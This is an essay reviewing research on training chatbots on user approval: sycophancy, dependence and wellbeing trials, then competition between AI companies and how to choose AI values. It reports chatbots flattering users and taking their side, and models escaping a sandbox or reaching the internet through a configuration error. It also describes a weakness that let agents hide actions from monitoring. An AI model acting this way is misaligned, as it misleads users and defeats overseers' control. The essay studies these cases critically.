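Social media companies faced this problem before chatbot companies did. In 2023 Twitter's algorithm chose posts for each user by predicting how they would engage with them, for example by replying or lingering for two minutes. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether these choices gave people what they said they wanted. They recruited 806 American users over about two weeks that February. For each user, they collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown and the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the posts in mixed order and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted more like it.

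The posts the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the newest posts, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores vary. Researchers often call a difference of 0.2 SD small and one of 0.5 SD moderate. The political posts it chose were angrier still, and its posts made readers feel worse about the other political side, by 0.17 SD. Yet people rated the algorithm's posts very slightly more worth seeing overall, by 0.06 SD, so it wasn't showing them things they generally disliked. For political posts, though, they preferred the newest ones, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm chose their posts, so time spent was a poor guide to which political posts they wanted.

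Milli and colleagues then re-ranked about twenty posts for each person by what that person had said they wanted. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because it contained fewer posts from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before. A feed that follows people's stated wishes could make them feel better but leave them less informed about the people they disagree with. A larger pool might have included civil posts from opponents. These were probably scarce among the twenty or so posts, about half of which the engagement algorithm had picked.

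The study captured people's reactions at a single moment, so it can't show lasting effects on anyone's life. Its participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the feed had no significant effect on hostility between political groups over periods of up to three months.

### Advice that takes your side

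The easiest way for a chatbot to please someone who describes a quarrel is to agree with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 language models did this. Across several kinds of request, the models approved of what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

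Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on how such agreement affects people. In the most realistic one, 800 Americans each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages. Both versions of the chatbot were GPT-4o. One was told to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified, and the other as unreasonable and unjustified, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

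People who talked to the agreeable version came away more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. The effects on judgement were larger in the other two experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in disputes from the Reddit forum and read a single reply. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one. Neither a friendlier tone nor telling people that a human had written the reply changed its effect on their judgement.

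These experiments show convincingly that people like agreement and that one conversation can change how they see a quarrel. They are weaker evidence that the agreeable chatbot made people's judgement worse. In the live experiment, the researchers chose ambiguous conflicts, and nobody established who had been right. They also told the comparison chatbot to disapprove, so some of the difference may come from it persuading blameless people that they had behaved badly. The imagined disputes are better evidence, because forum users had already reached a verdict on each one. There was no neutral version, partly because participants often took neutral replies as agreement. In all three experiments, people stated their intentions straight after reading or chatting, and the researchers did not follow up to see whether any friendships suffered.

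The figures for the 11 models are also becoming outdated, because the tests took place between March and August 2025 on models such as GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Newer models may flatter people less, but there is little reason to think people have become less susceptible to it.

### When users hand over their judgement

Anthropic has looked for similar patterns in real use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. About 60% were with Claude Sonnet 4.5. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had other Claude models read and classify the conversations.

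They looked for conversations in which Claude might distort someone's beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over actions that ought to express their own values. For instance, some users relied on Claude for every message they sent to a romantic interest, including the exact words, the emojis and how many hours to wait before replying. A few came back full of regret after sending them, saying things like "it wasn't me".

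Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But the researchers point out that at 100 million conversations a day, this rate would produce about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate and severe cases together accounted for about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and less than 1% of those about software.

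In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes gave a higher score to the answer that took more of the decision away from the user. Training an AI on either users' ratings or the reward model's scores could therefore make the problem worse.

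This is a correlation, and in some cases it has an innocent explanation, since people who ask someone else to decide may just be glad to have a decision. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference isn't harmful in itself, as when patients reasonably defer to doctors, so they mostly report a *potential* for harm. Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone values or what they did next.

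The classification is rough too. The classifier's ratings were within one step of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four steps, so rating a "mild" case as "moderate" would count as a success.

Signs of actual harm were even rarer. In 0.048% of conversations the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their own values. The true figures are probably higher, because someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never return to say so. Most of those who had adopted false beliefs still held them, and some thanked Claude. Asking users whether they regret a conversation would therefore miss many of the worst cases.

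### What changes over a month

Testing whether a chatbot gradually makes someone lonelier takes more than one conversation. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI (2025) had 981 adults use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

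By the end of the month, participants were on average slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people. Every participant used ChatGPT, so we can't tell whether it caused either change. The holidays or the season might have caused them instead.

People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for where they had started on each measure. This doesn't show that longer use caused the changes, because the researchers did not assign anyone to use it for longer. A bad week at work, for example, could make someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to ChatGPT.

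The randomized comparison gives firmer evidence, and the differences it found were small. At the same amount of daily use, people with the expressive voice scored 0.11 points lower for emotional dependence than people using text, on a five-point scale, and 0.03 points lower for loneliness, on a four-point scale. These advantages faded among heavy users. Still, participants spent the most time with the expressive voice, so the result counts against the idea that anything more engaging is worse for people. But because the voice affected how long people talked, adjusting for time removes part of any effect the voice had.

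Since everyone in the trial used the same underlying model, the trial can't show what training on approval does. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came closer by varying a quality that wins approval. In an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, they found a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. They added or subtracted this pattern in different amounts to produce five versions of the model. The coldest was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, claimed to have its own experiences and showed interest in the user as a friend might.

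The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomized whether each person discussed their emotions and personal life or British politics, and whether the AI could draw on that person's earlier conversations. Access to earlier conversations made little difference to most results. The table compares people assigned to the two warm versions with people assigned to the two cold ones.

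| Outcome | Warm versions minus cold versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was, first conversation (0–100) | +11 |
| How engaging the AI was, twentieth conversation (0–100) | +4 |
| How helpful the AI was (0–100) | +0.2 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future (scale of 0–100) | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after the month | 0.00 SD |
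| Social health after the month | +0.04 SD |

Over time, people liked the warm versions less and the cold versions more. They grew sadder about parting from the AI over the month, especially from the warm versions, but felt less understood by it. At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to it.

A company that asked people after one conversation would have chosen a warm version by a wide margin. After a month, the margin would have been much smaller, but the choice would probably have been the same. Users' wellbeing was no different with the warm version, and the company could not have learned this from either answer. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on emotional health runs from −0.05 to 0.05 SD, so a month of warmth almost certainly did little good or harm to the average person.

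Because averages can hide people who fare badly, Kirk and colleagues compared changes in how much each person liked the AI with changes in how sad they felt at parting from it. Both rose together for 45% of people, as they might in a growing friendship. But 23% grew sadder at parting while liking the AI less, a pattern the researchers associate with dependency. About four more people in every hundred showed this pattern with a warm version of the AI than with a cold one. When warm versions were combined with emotional topics, the figure was about nine in every hundred. These trends in people's ratings over four weeks are not diagnoses of addiction.

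The trial also gives some evidence that an AI can change the preferences by which people later judge it, a worry that was only theoretical in the cases of Bob and the conspiracy theories. People who used a warm version for a month wanted more AI companionship afterwards. In a second trial, 1,506 people had only one conversation each, and the AI's warmth made no detectable difference to how much AI companionship they wanted a month later. The most appealing version was moderately warm, at 0.5 on a scale where 1 is the warmest. Kirk and colleagues placed the median model released in 2025 at about 0.28, so ordinary chatbots may already be fairly close to the level at which people become most attached.

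The evidence is much less clear on whether talking to an AI for a month is better than not doing so. The researchers compared the two trials, but they had not randomly assigned people between them. In that comparison, people who discussed politics every day ended the month in better emotional health than people who had a single conversation, but people who discussed their feelings did not. Within the main trial, where assignment was random, those who discussed their feelings were 0.06 SD worse off than those who discussed politics, which is a tiny difference but the opposite of what most people would expect.

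### Chatbots that aim to treat people

Chatbots designed as therapy have done better. In the best-known recent trial, which involved 210 patients, Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested a month of treatment with Therabot, a generative AI chatbot, for conditions such as depression and anxiety. *The Digital Mirror*, a review of AI in mental health care, cites the trial among the evidence that such systems can reduce anxiety and depressive symptoms in the short term.

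*Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, another review, covers 14 studies of chatbots that teach people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Depressive symptoms fell in the short term, but the results for anxiety were mixed. In the earliest randomised trial, college students used a chatbot called Woebot for two weeks, while a comparison group received only information. The Woebot group ended up about 0.44 standard deviations less depressed. If scores follow a bell curve, the average Woebot user was less depressed than about 67% of the comparison group. Anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups.

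An effect of 0.44 SD is far larger than any effect on wellbeing that Kirk and colleagues found, but the two results are compatible. Woebot's developers built it around an established therapy, and the researchers compared it with an information sheet. Kirk and colleagues compared two styles of general conversation, and many of their participants had few symptoms to relieve. The therapy trials show that talking to software can make people less depressed when someone has designed it to do that. They don't show that a company would produce the same software by training on ratings. Ratings would still be useful, because a therapy chatbot that patients dislike will not help them for long.

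Depression is also only part of one of VanderWeele's domains. A few weeks of treatment could relieve someone's symptoms without changing their friendships or sense of purpose, and the trials were too short to show how long the relief lasts.

### Why a model's score is not enough

Following people for months is expensive, so companies would like to score the model instead. Suppose a company wrote 600 questions covering VanderWeele's domains, such as what to do about a friend who has stopped calling. It could have its chatbot answer them, use a second model to mark each answer out of 100 against experts' notes, and publish the average as a flourishing score.

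Cheng and colleagues produced their figures for flattery in much the same way. For questions that did not have a fixed choice of answers, they used GPT-4o to label each reply and then calculated

endorsement rate = approving replies / (approving replies + disapproving replies)

The rate excludes replies that took no explicit side. On general requests for advice, a typical model took a clear side in only 885 of 3,027 replies, so the rate covers less than a third of them. The researchers also counted in other ways and still found that models approved more often than people.

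Even a well-made score rates only what the chatbot writes. A chatbot would get full marks for advising the lonely man to ring his sister, but he might feel better just for having asked and come back the next night without ringing her. If this went on for ten nights, the same advice would score just as well on the last. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people found the warm and cold versions equally helpful, so a test of helpfulness could easily have missed the difference in how attached they became.

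Another problem is that if developers trained the second model on people's ratings, it may also give high marks to the kind of answer that raters like. Its scores would then repeat the mistake they were supposed to detect. Scores are more useful for finding faults than for showing that a chatbot helps people, since a chatbot can pass the test and still do its users no good. If a chatbot encourages people to forge a signature, for example, that is a fault whether or not anyone takes the advice.

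### The trial that would settle more

The evidence so far supports a limited criticism of training on approval. People's immediate reactions poorly predict what they will like a month later, and training on those reactions can reward replies that weaken people's judgement. But none of these studies compared the lives of people who used a model trained on approval with those of people who used a model trained on something else. They also don't show that the average user is worse off for using a chatbot. The measured effects on general wellbeing are close to zero, and the clearest signs of serious harm come from a small fraction of conversations.

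A better trial would start with two copies of the same model. The company would train one on ratings people gave right after each reply, and the other on people's considered aims. For example, people might write down in January that they wanted to see more of their friends, then report each month how much the chatbot had helped. The researchers would then randomly assign new users to one model or the other for at least a year, without telling them which.

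They would also need a group without either chatbot, to find out whether both were good for people or both were bad. In a pilot trial reported in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT, or a group that only completed the assessments. Keeping a group away from chatbots for a year would be much harder because, according to Laukkonen and colleagues, more than a billion people now use AI systems each month.

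The trial would have to be large. As a rule of thumb, researchers need about 16/d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations. With about 60 people per group, a trial can reliably detect only differences of around half a standard deviation or more. Detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, at the edge of what Kirk and colleagues could rule out, would take about 6,400 people per group, though adjusting for how participants were doing at the start would reduce this number considerably. Such a small effect would still be worth looking for, because a slight average change across a billion people could matter more than a large change among the patients of one clinic.

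The chatbot may have changed how users judge their own lives, so the researchers should not rely on what users report. They could ask friends and relatives how often they see the person, and test whether students can solve problems without the chatbot. They could also take it away from everyone for the last month and see who struggles. Laukkonen and colleagues suspect that a model trained towards flourishing would flatter people less, even without a separate effort to prevent flattery. The trial could check this by comparing how the two models respond to people who are in the wrong.

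People's aims may change during the year, possibly because of the chatbot. Someone who wanted more friends in January might say in June that the chatbot is company enough. An interviewer who didn't know which model she had used could ask her why, and the researchers could report her progress toward both the old aim and the new one. If the approval-trained model did better only on the new aims, it may have persuaded people to want what it offered, though some of them might have changed their minds for good reasons.

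Even this trial could miss the worst outcomes. If one user in ten thousand came to believe in a conspiracy against them and left their family over it, a group of 6,400 people would probably contain no such case. To find such cases, researchers would still have to search millions of real conversations, as Anthropic did, and then ask some of the users, with their permission, what happened next.

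## Whether deliberate choices can hold under competition

Suppose the year-long trial found that people lived better with the chatbot trained on their considered aims, but spent less time and money on it. A company that switched to this chatbot would help its users but lose income it needed for the next model. If a rival kept the other chatbot and grew faster, most people might end up using the rival's. If competition then drove the first company out, its choice to serve people well would do them little good.

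In July 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a talk on whether goodness can compete. By goodness he means things such as consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure and concern for the weak. Competition rewards power, which is not the same as goodness. The fear is that fierce enough competition would preserve good things only as far as they add to power, just as a demanding employer may allow only as much holiday as keeps staff productive. Carlsmith is considering the very long run, and he assumes that a good future would need at least some powerful people or AI systems to care about what is good.

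### Losing the job but keeping the say

Carlsmith thinks machines will eventually outcompete human workers at almost every job. The idea that everyone will still want a human priest or poet doesn't reassure him, because the customers would still need a source of income. But people's values may remain competitive even if their work does not. When parents hire a guard for their children, the guard does the work, but the parents' care for the children directs it. AI systems could similarly earn money and fight wars for people, then hand over the proceeds. This assumes that people keep their property and influence, which those who worry about gradual disempowerment doubt.

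AIs with good values might also lose out because it is harder to train an AI on those values than on clicks or ratings. Researchers call this extra difficulty an "alignment tax". Carlsmith supposes the tax is gone, so that anyone can aim an AI at any goal equally easily, and asks whether AIs with some goals would still outcompete others because of what those goals require.

### Races that everyone would like to stop

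In some races, every competitor ends up worse off than if they had all held back. Suppose two AI companies are each deciding whether to pause training while they improve their security. The table shows how well one company does, and the other faces the same choice.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 8 | 2 |
| Company continues | 10 | 4 |

Whatever the rival does, the company gains 2 by continuing. The rival reasons in the same way, so both continue and get 4 each, although they could each have had 8 by pausing. An enforceable agreement to pause solves this. Suppose continuing brings a penalty of 3. If the rival pauses, the company gets 8 by pausing and 7 by continuing. If the rival continues, the company gets 2 by pausing and 1 by continuing. The company therefore pauses in either case.

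Arms races work like this, and so might a race to settle space, in which each side burns most of the resources it finds to get there first. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such cases because nobody wants the waste for its own sake. Future technology may also make promises easier to check. For example, an AI inspector that both sides trusted could examine a rival's computers without revealing trade secrets.

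### Copying the winning strategy

A competitor who doesn't mind the waste is the harder problem. Paul Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption" is the main reason for thinking that good values have no built-in disadvantage even against such a competitor. Suppose a utilitarian is competing with an AI that wants only paperclips. Both need energy, factories and weapons, so the utilitarian can copy everything the AI does until the end, and then make happy lives instead of paperclips.

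People who try to keep their share of wealth by copying an AI's strategy must also be as willing as the AI to delay spending. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One spends nothing, and its wealth grows by 10% a year. The other spends a little each year on leisure and art, so its wealth grows by only 9%. The second group's share of the total falls from half to about 29% after a century and about 1% after five centuries.

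Owning 1% need not be a disaster for the group that spent a little, because it is still vastly richer than when it started. Its smaller share hurts it only if the other group can take what it has, or if there is nothing left for it to buy. The group that saves goes without leisure or art for five centuries, and after accumulating power for that long, its members may come to value power for its own sake.

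Carlsmith's hardest case is a competitor that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. He calls such competitors "locusts", though he came to regret the label. Suppose that burning everything in a galaxy would let a competitor reach the next one 1% sooner. A utilitarian would refuse because nothing would be left to make happy lives from, and a paperclip AI would refuse because nothing would be left to make paperclips from, but locusts would do it. Anyone who copied them to keep up would lose the galaxy's resources too. Pointing out the waste wouldn't persuade the locusts to stop, because burning the galaxy is what they want.

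Copying can also fail against less extreme rivals. Someone who won't lie or steal cannot copy a strategy that depends on lying and stealing. If the most productive economy ran on miserable digital workers, an actor who cared about those workers would have to accept a less productive one. A country that protects its human citizens has to keep the air breathable and stop diseases, while a rival without human citizens does not. Careless actors may also move faster than those who stop to ask whether they are doing something terrible. Carlsmith adds that liberal democracies succeeded over the past century, but that this period covers only a small sample of the ways to organise a society, and more competitive and much nastier ones may exist.

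A member of his audience objected that these handicaps could affect bad actors too, since a cruel government may also have rules it refuses to break or a weak population it wants to protect. Carlsmith granted that choosing the rival made his case easier. It would be extraordinary to claim that no possible value system could beat good values, but the rivals that actually arise may not include the dangerous ones. He also doubts that there is a single scale of competitiveness, since a shark would beat a gorilla in water but not on land.

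Good values can also bring advantages, because others may prefer to deal with someone who keeps promises and does not exploit them. But this rewards kindness only towards those who have something to offer in return, which excludes animals such as chickens.

Carlsmith is unsure how bad a world of locusts would be. The locusts would need to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be highly intelligent, and consciousness may come with any intelligence that can reflect on itself. Their world might also be as varied as an ecosystem. Robin Hanson, who expects descendants' values to keep changing under competition, would find such a world more acceptable than most people. Carlsmith thinks it could still be terrible, and that the risk is too great to just let competition run.

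### Whether anyone can stop competing

According to the strategy-stealing argument, good actors can wait to use their resources on what they value, so it matters whether competition ever eases enough to let them. This could happen if one AI became so powerful that nothing threatened it, or if many AI systems became able to design successors that shared their values exactly. In the second case, the division of power between different values would stay roughly fixed, and each group could use its share as it liked. People who expect either outcome say that values and competition will "decouple".

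The opposing argument is that passing on values exactly takes effort, and that actors who skip it will pull ahead. Suppose a careless AI designs a successor every nine months, while a careful one spends three more months on each successor to check that it has the same values. After three years, the careless line has produced four successors and the careful line three. If each generation is twice as capable as the last, capability has grown 16-fold in the careless line and 8-fold in the careful one.

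Actors who take no care to pass on their values may have powerful descendants that want something else entirely, but those who take too much care will fall behind, even if their descendants stay faithful. Selection would then favour a moderate amount of care, and values would keep shifting indefinitely. An AI that planned to compete for a million years and then serve human values might no longer have those values by the end.

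Human history offers weak support for this. The most powerful countries today are not the ones that try hardest to control what their citizens think, and some countries have spread their influence through colonies that later broke away. But human values are hard to preserve because people die, cannot copy themselves and cannot read one another's minds. AI systems may not have these problems, although an AI that can redesign its own mind has more ways to change its values by accident.

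Even a single world government might not escape competition, because its departments, factions and programs would still compete for its resources, and suppressing them all could bring the decay that Hanson fears. Present choices still matter if competition continues. Animals have competed harshly for hundreds of millions of years and still carry features from distant ancestors, because much of what succeeds depends on what already exists. People could therefore influence the values of the far future, though they could not make them permanent.

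If values do keep shifting, Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition and similar plans become harder to carry out, because the AI would have to keep its goal while rebuilding itself many times and competing with rivals that could change theirs. But an AI built only to make paperclips would face the same difficulty, so a single arbitrary goal would also be less likely to determine the future.

### Defence, agreements and the price of control

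A group with good values doesn't need to outcompete others if it can keep what it has. Stars are so far apart that whoever reaches one first might be able to defend it with a small part of its resources, while an attacker would have to send far more. One reader of Carlsmith's talk thought it about 80% likely that defence has this advantage. By that estimate, letting locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value on average.

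That estimate depends on physics that nobody understands well. The most efficient structures in space may be too big to dodge an attack, and there may be ways to destroy a region of space that no defence could stop. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are that defence would win. Even a perfect defence protects only those who have already claimed territory, so a society that spent a thousand years reflecting before expanding into space might find the best places taken.

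The other hope is an agreement not to create locusts and to stop anyone who tries, which everyone else could keep even though locusts would not do so willingly. Another member of Carlsmith's audience proposed an agreement that would permit every value system except the few dangerous ones. Carlsmith replied that it helps if the dangerous range really is narrow. Someone would still have to detect these systems before they grew powerful, which might require limits on who could settle space, build weapons or create new minds.

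Whoever enforced such limits would be very powerful. Carlsmith compares them to Cronus, who in Greek myth ate his children to stop them from overthrowing him. He warns that people who call for central control tend to picture the version they would like best, but may get a tyranny, or a monopoly that stops everyone else from learning and experimenting. He still concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of control over competition, at least over locusts. Liberal democracies already put targeted limits on capitalism. His answer, which he accepts is rather boring, is "the right mix" of freedom and control.

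### Slowing down alone

AI companies now face a much smaller version of this problem. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its unconditional pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. By June it was calling for ways to make a coordinated slowdown credible, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the company's in-house research institute promised to help build the systems needed for it. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms and society, told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine, and he described a slowdown as "literally impossible".

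In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They also said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is the problem in the table. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting a deliberate pace, but did not say when those tools should be used.

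OpenAI paused frontier training twice. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the first pause came in August, after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It also shelved the planned release of a new model that month. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), training resumed on 1 October, after the company had cut off internet access and set teams of AI agents to look for ways out. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that the pause lasted 11 days.

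These pauses contradict the simplest reading of the table, in which a company never stops while its rivals continue. But the September pause ended quickly, and both pauses followed failures in OpenAI's own security. Another escape could have been very expensive for OpenAI, so it had selfish reasons to stop. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which suggests the September pause was useful. In a separate review, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, found more weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

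### Competing to look careful

Shortly before the second pause, rivals had started discussing slowing down together. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes a staff meeting where Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with other companies. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its export controls. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

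In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) explains why he expects one company's example to matter. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which market-like forces spread responsible practices. Amodei asks candidates who join Anthropic because of such a practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

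In the table, a good reputation works like the penalty. If recruits and customers who value caution add 3 to the company's result whenever it pauses, pausing gets it 11 instead of 10 or 5 instead of 4, depending on its rival's choice, so it pauses either way. This could work well for practices that take little effort, such as publishing a safety report. A much larger bonus would be needed to make up for falling a year behind. Amodei also says that the effect is strongest when the careful company is in the lead, which gives that company a reason to keep racing. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore pulls others into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better practices. He adds that companies have given evaluators some access but not the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

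Anthropic has also accepted some delay. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment. It may delay again if this work is not ready. It is also trying out a rule that after training a model that advances the frontier, it waits 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable. Work on safety and security can go ahead during the wait.

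Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work. It kept releasing products, including a new Claude model ten days after the September essay. The blog still accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because Anthropic mentioned the delay in its October filing before selling shares to the public, and a false statement there could bring legal trouble. Anthropic also warned investors in the filing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. The blog quotes Amodei as saying that holding back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

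So a company can survive a delay of months, at least if it starts with a lead of months. No comparable case shows whether a company could survive a delay that dropped it from first place to fourth.

### Asking for a rule

On 30 November the companies again asked for limits that would bind all of them. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to improve the next one. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), OpenAI wants companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold, and warns that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it was far beyond human understanding. OpenAI also values competition, because it gives people choice and helps to prevent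 a concentration of power. But whoever sets the limits will gain power over everyone else, so OpenAI faces Carlsmith's dilemma on a small scale.

Anthropic has chosen a 14-day wait for itself and wants a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone. Some arithmetic suggests why. Suppose a company normally takes either six months or one month to produce each new generation of AI, and the full wait is added to that time.

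| Wait after each model | Extra time if a generation takes 180 days | Extra time if it takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 8% | 47% |
| 90 days | 50% | 300% |

A company could probably survive taking 8% longer than its rivals, but not 50% longer for several years. These figures are upper limits, because the company could do other useful work while it waited. The second column shows why restraint in 2026 is a poor guide to what companies will do later. If AI speeds up AI research, the same 14-day wait will put a company much further behind its rivals, at the time when Amodei thinks waiting matters most.

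Governments had not imposed such a rule by early December. Ya Libnan reports that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford. Anthropic could bear the fixed costs of evaluators and audits more easily than a start-up could. But Amodei's proposals apply to companies at or near the frontier, so they would exempt most of the small custom models that Sacks wants to protect. When officials met the companies on 3 December to discuss the voluntary accord signed at the White House, they set dates for audits and internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), but announced none for a slower pace.

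The companies were still asking for a joint limit and had not agreed on one. Agreement is difficult partly because each company would have to know what the others were doing. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September, proposes common measurements and shared rules for reporting incidents, which would help. A company can announce its own pause without these, but it has little reason to rely on a rival's pause that it cannot check.

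If the companies agree on a pace and keep to it, they will show that rivals can escape a race they all say they fear. Carlsmith is already fairly optimistic about races of that kind. If they fail, it may be because they lacked the tools the employees asked for, so their failure would not prove that good values always lose. Neither result would be much evidence about locusts. The people who run today's companies want to stay alive, and governments could still shut any of these companies down, which nobody could do to a competitor that had spread across several galaxies.

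## Who should choose the values, and which institutions could keep a good future open

A rule that slowed down every AI company would give people more time to decide what AI should value, but somebody would still have to make that decision, and at present the companies do. One alternative is to ask everyone the AI affects and combine their answers, but this is difficult.

### When a vote gives no answer

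Suppose 100 people vote on what a chatbot should do when the lonely man asks it to talk until morning. It could keep talking, talk while advising him to sleep, or stop at midnight. Forty people care most about his freedom and rank the options talk, advise, stop. Thirty-five care most about his health and rank them advise, stop, talk. The other twenty-five dislike nagging. They want the chatbot to set a firm limit, but if it won't, they would rather it talk without giving advice, so they rank them stop, talk, advise.

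Talking beats advising by 65 votes to 35, and advising beats stopping by 75 to 25, but stopping beats talking by 60 to 40. Whichever option the company chooses, a majority would prefer another. Korinek and Balwit's example with three voters has the same problem. With larger groups, we can also see how much the result depends on the voting method.

| Method | Winner |
|---|---|
| Most first choices | Talk, with 40 |
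| Two points for a first choice, one for a second | Advise, with 110 points to 105 for talk and 85 for stop |
| Talk against advise, then the winner against stop | Stop |

Whoever sets the order of the votes in the last method can choose the result. For example, "talk" wins if the first vote is between "advise" and "stop", but "advise" wins if the first vote is between "talk" and "stop".

Many real disagreements do not form a cycle. If the twenty-five came to prefer advising to talking, advising would beat talking by 60 to 40 and still beat stopping by 75 to 25. Discussion can therefore help even when most people keep their first choice.

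### Principles from a fair process

Gabriel argued in 2020 that the main task is to find fair principles that people with very different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, and that this does not require proving which principles are true. He considered three ways to find them. The first is to look for principles that people from different cultures may already accept for different reasons, such as basic human rights. The second is to ask which principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. The third is for people to debate and vote.

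In *A Matter of Principle*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) criticise two common targets for alignment: the user's intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. They think neither gives an AI enough guidance when it deals with many people in different settings. They also think both rest on the wrong kind of justification, because neither gives the people affected a reason to accept what the AI does. For example, if a bank's AI sells loans with hidden fees because the bank wants it to, the bank's wishes don't give borrowers a reason to accept this. Gabriel and Keeling conclude that AI should follow principles chosen through a fair process.

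This makes agreement easier, because people often accept a decision they dislike if they had a fair chance to influence it. But they also have to agree on the process, and once the 100 voters know one another's rankings, each group has a reason to favour the method that gives it the best result. They would do better to settle the method before they know who will win, as countries try to do with election law.

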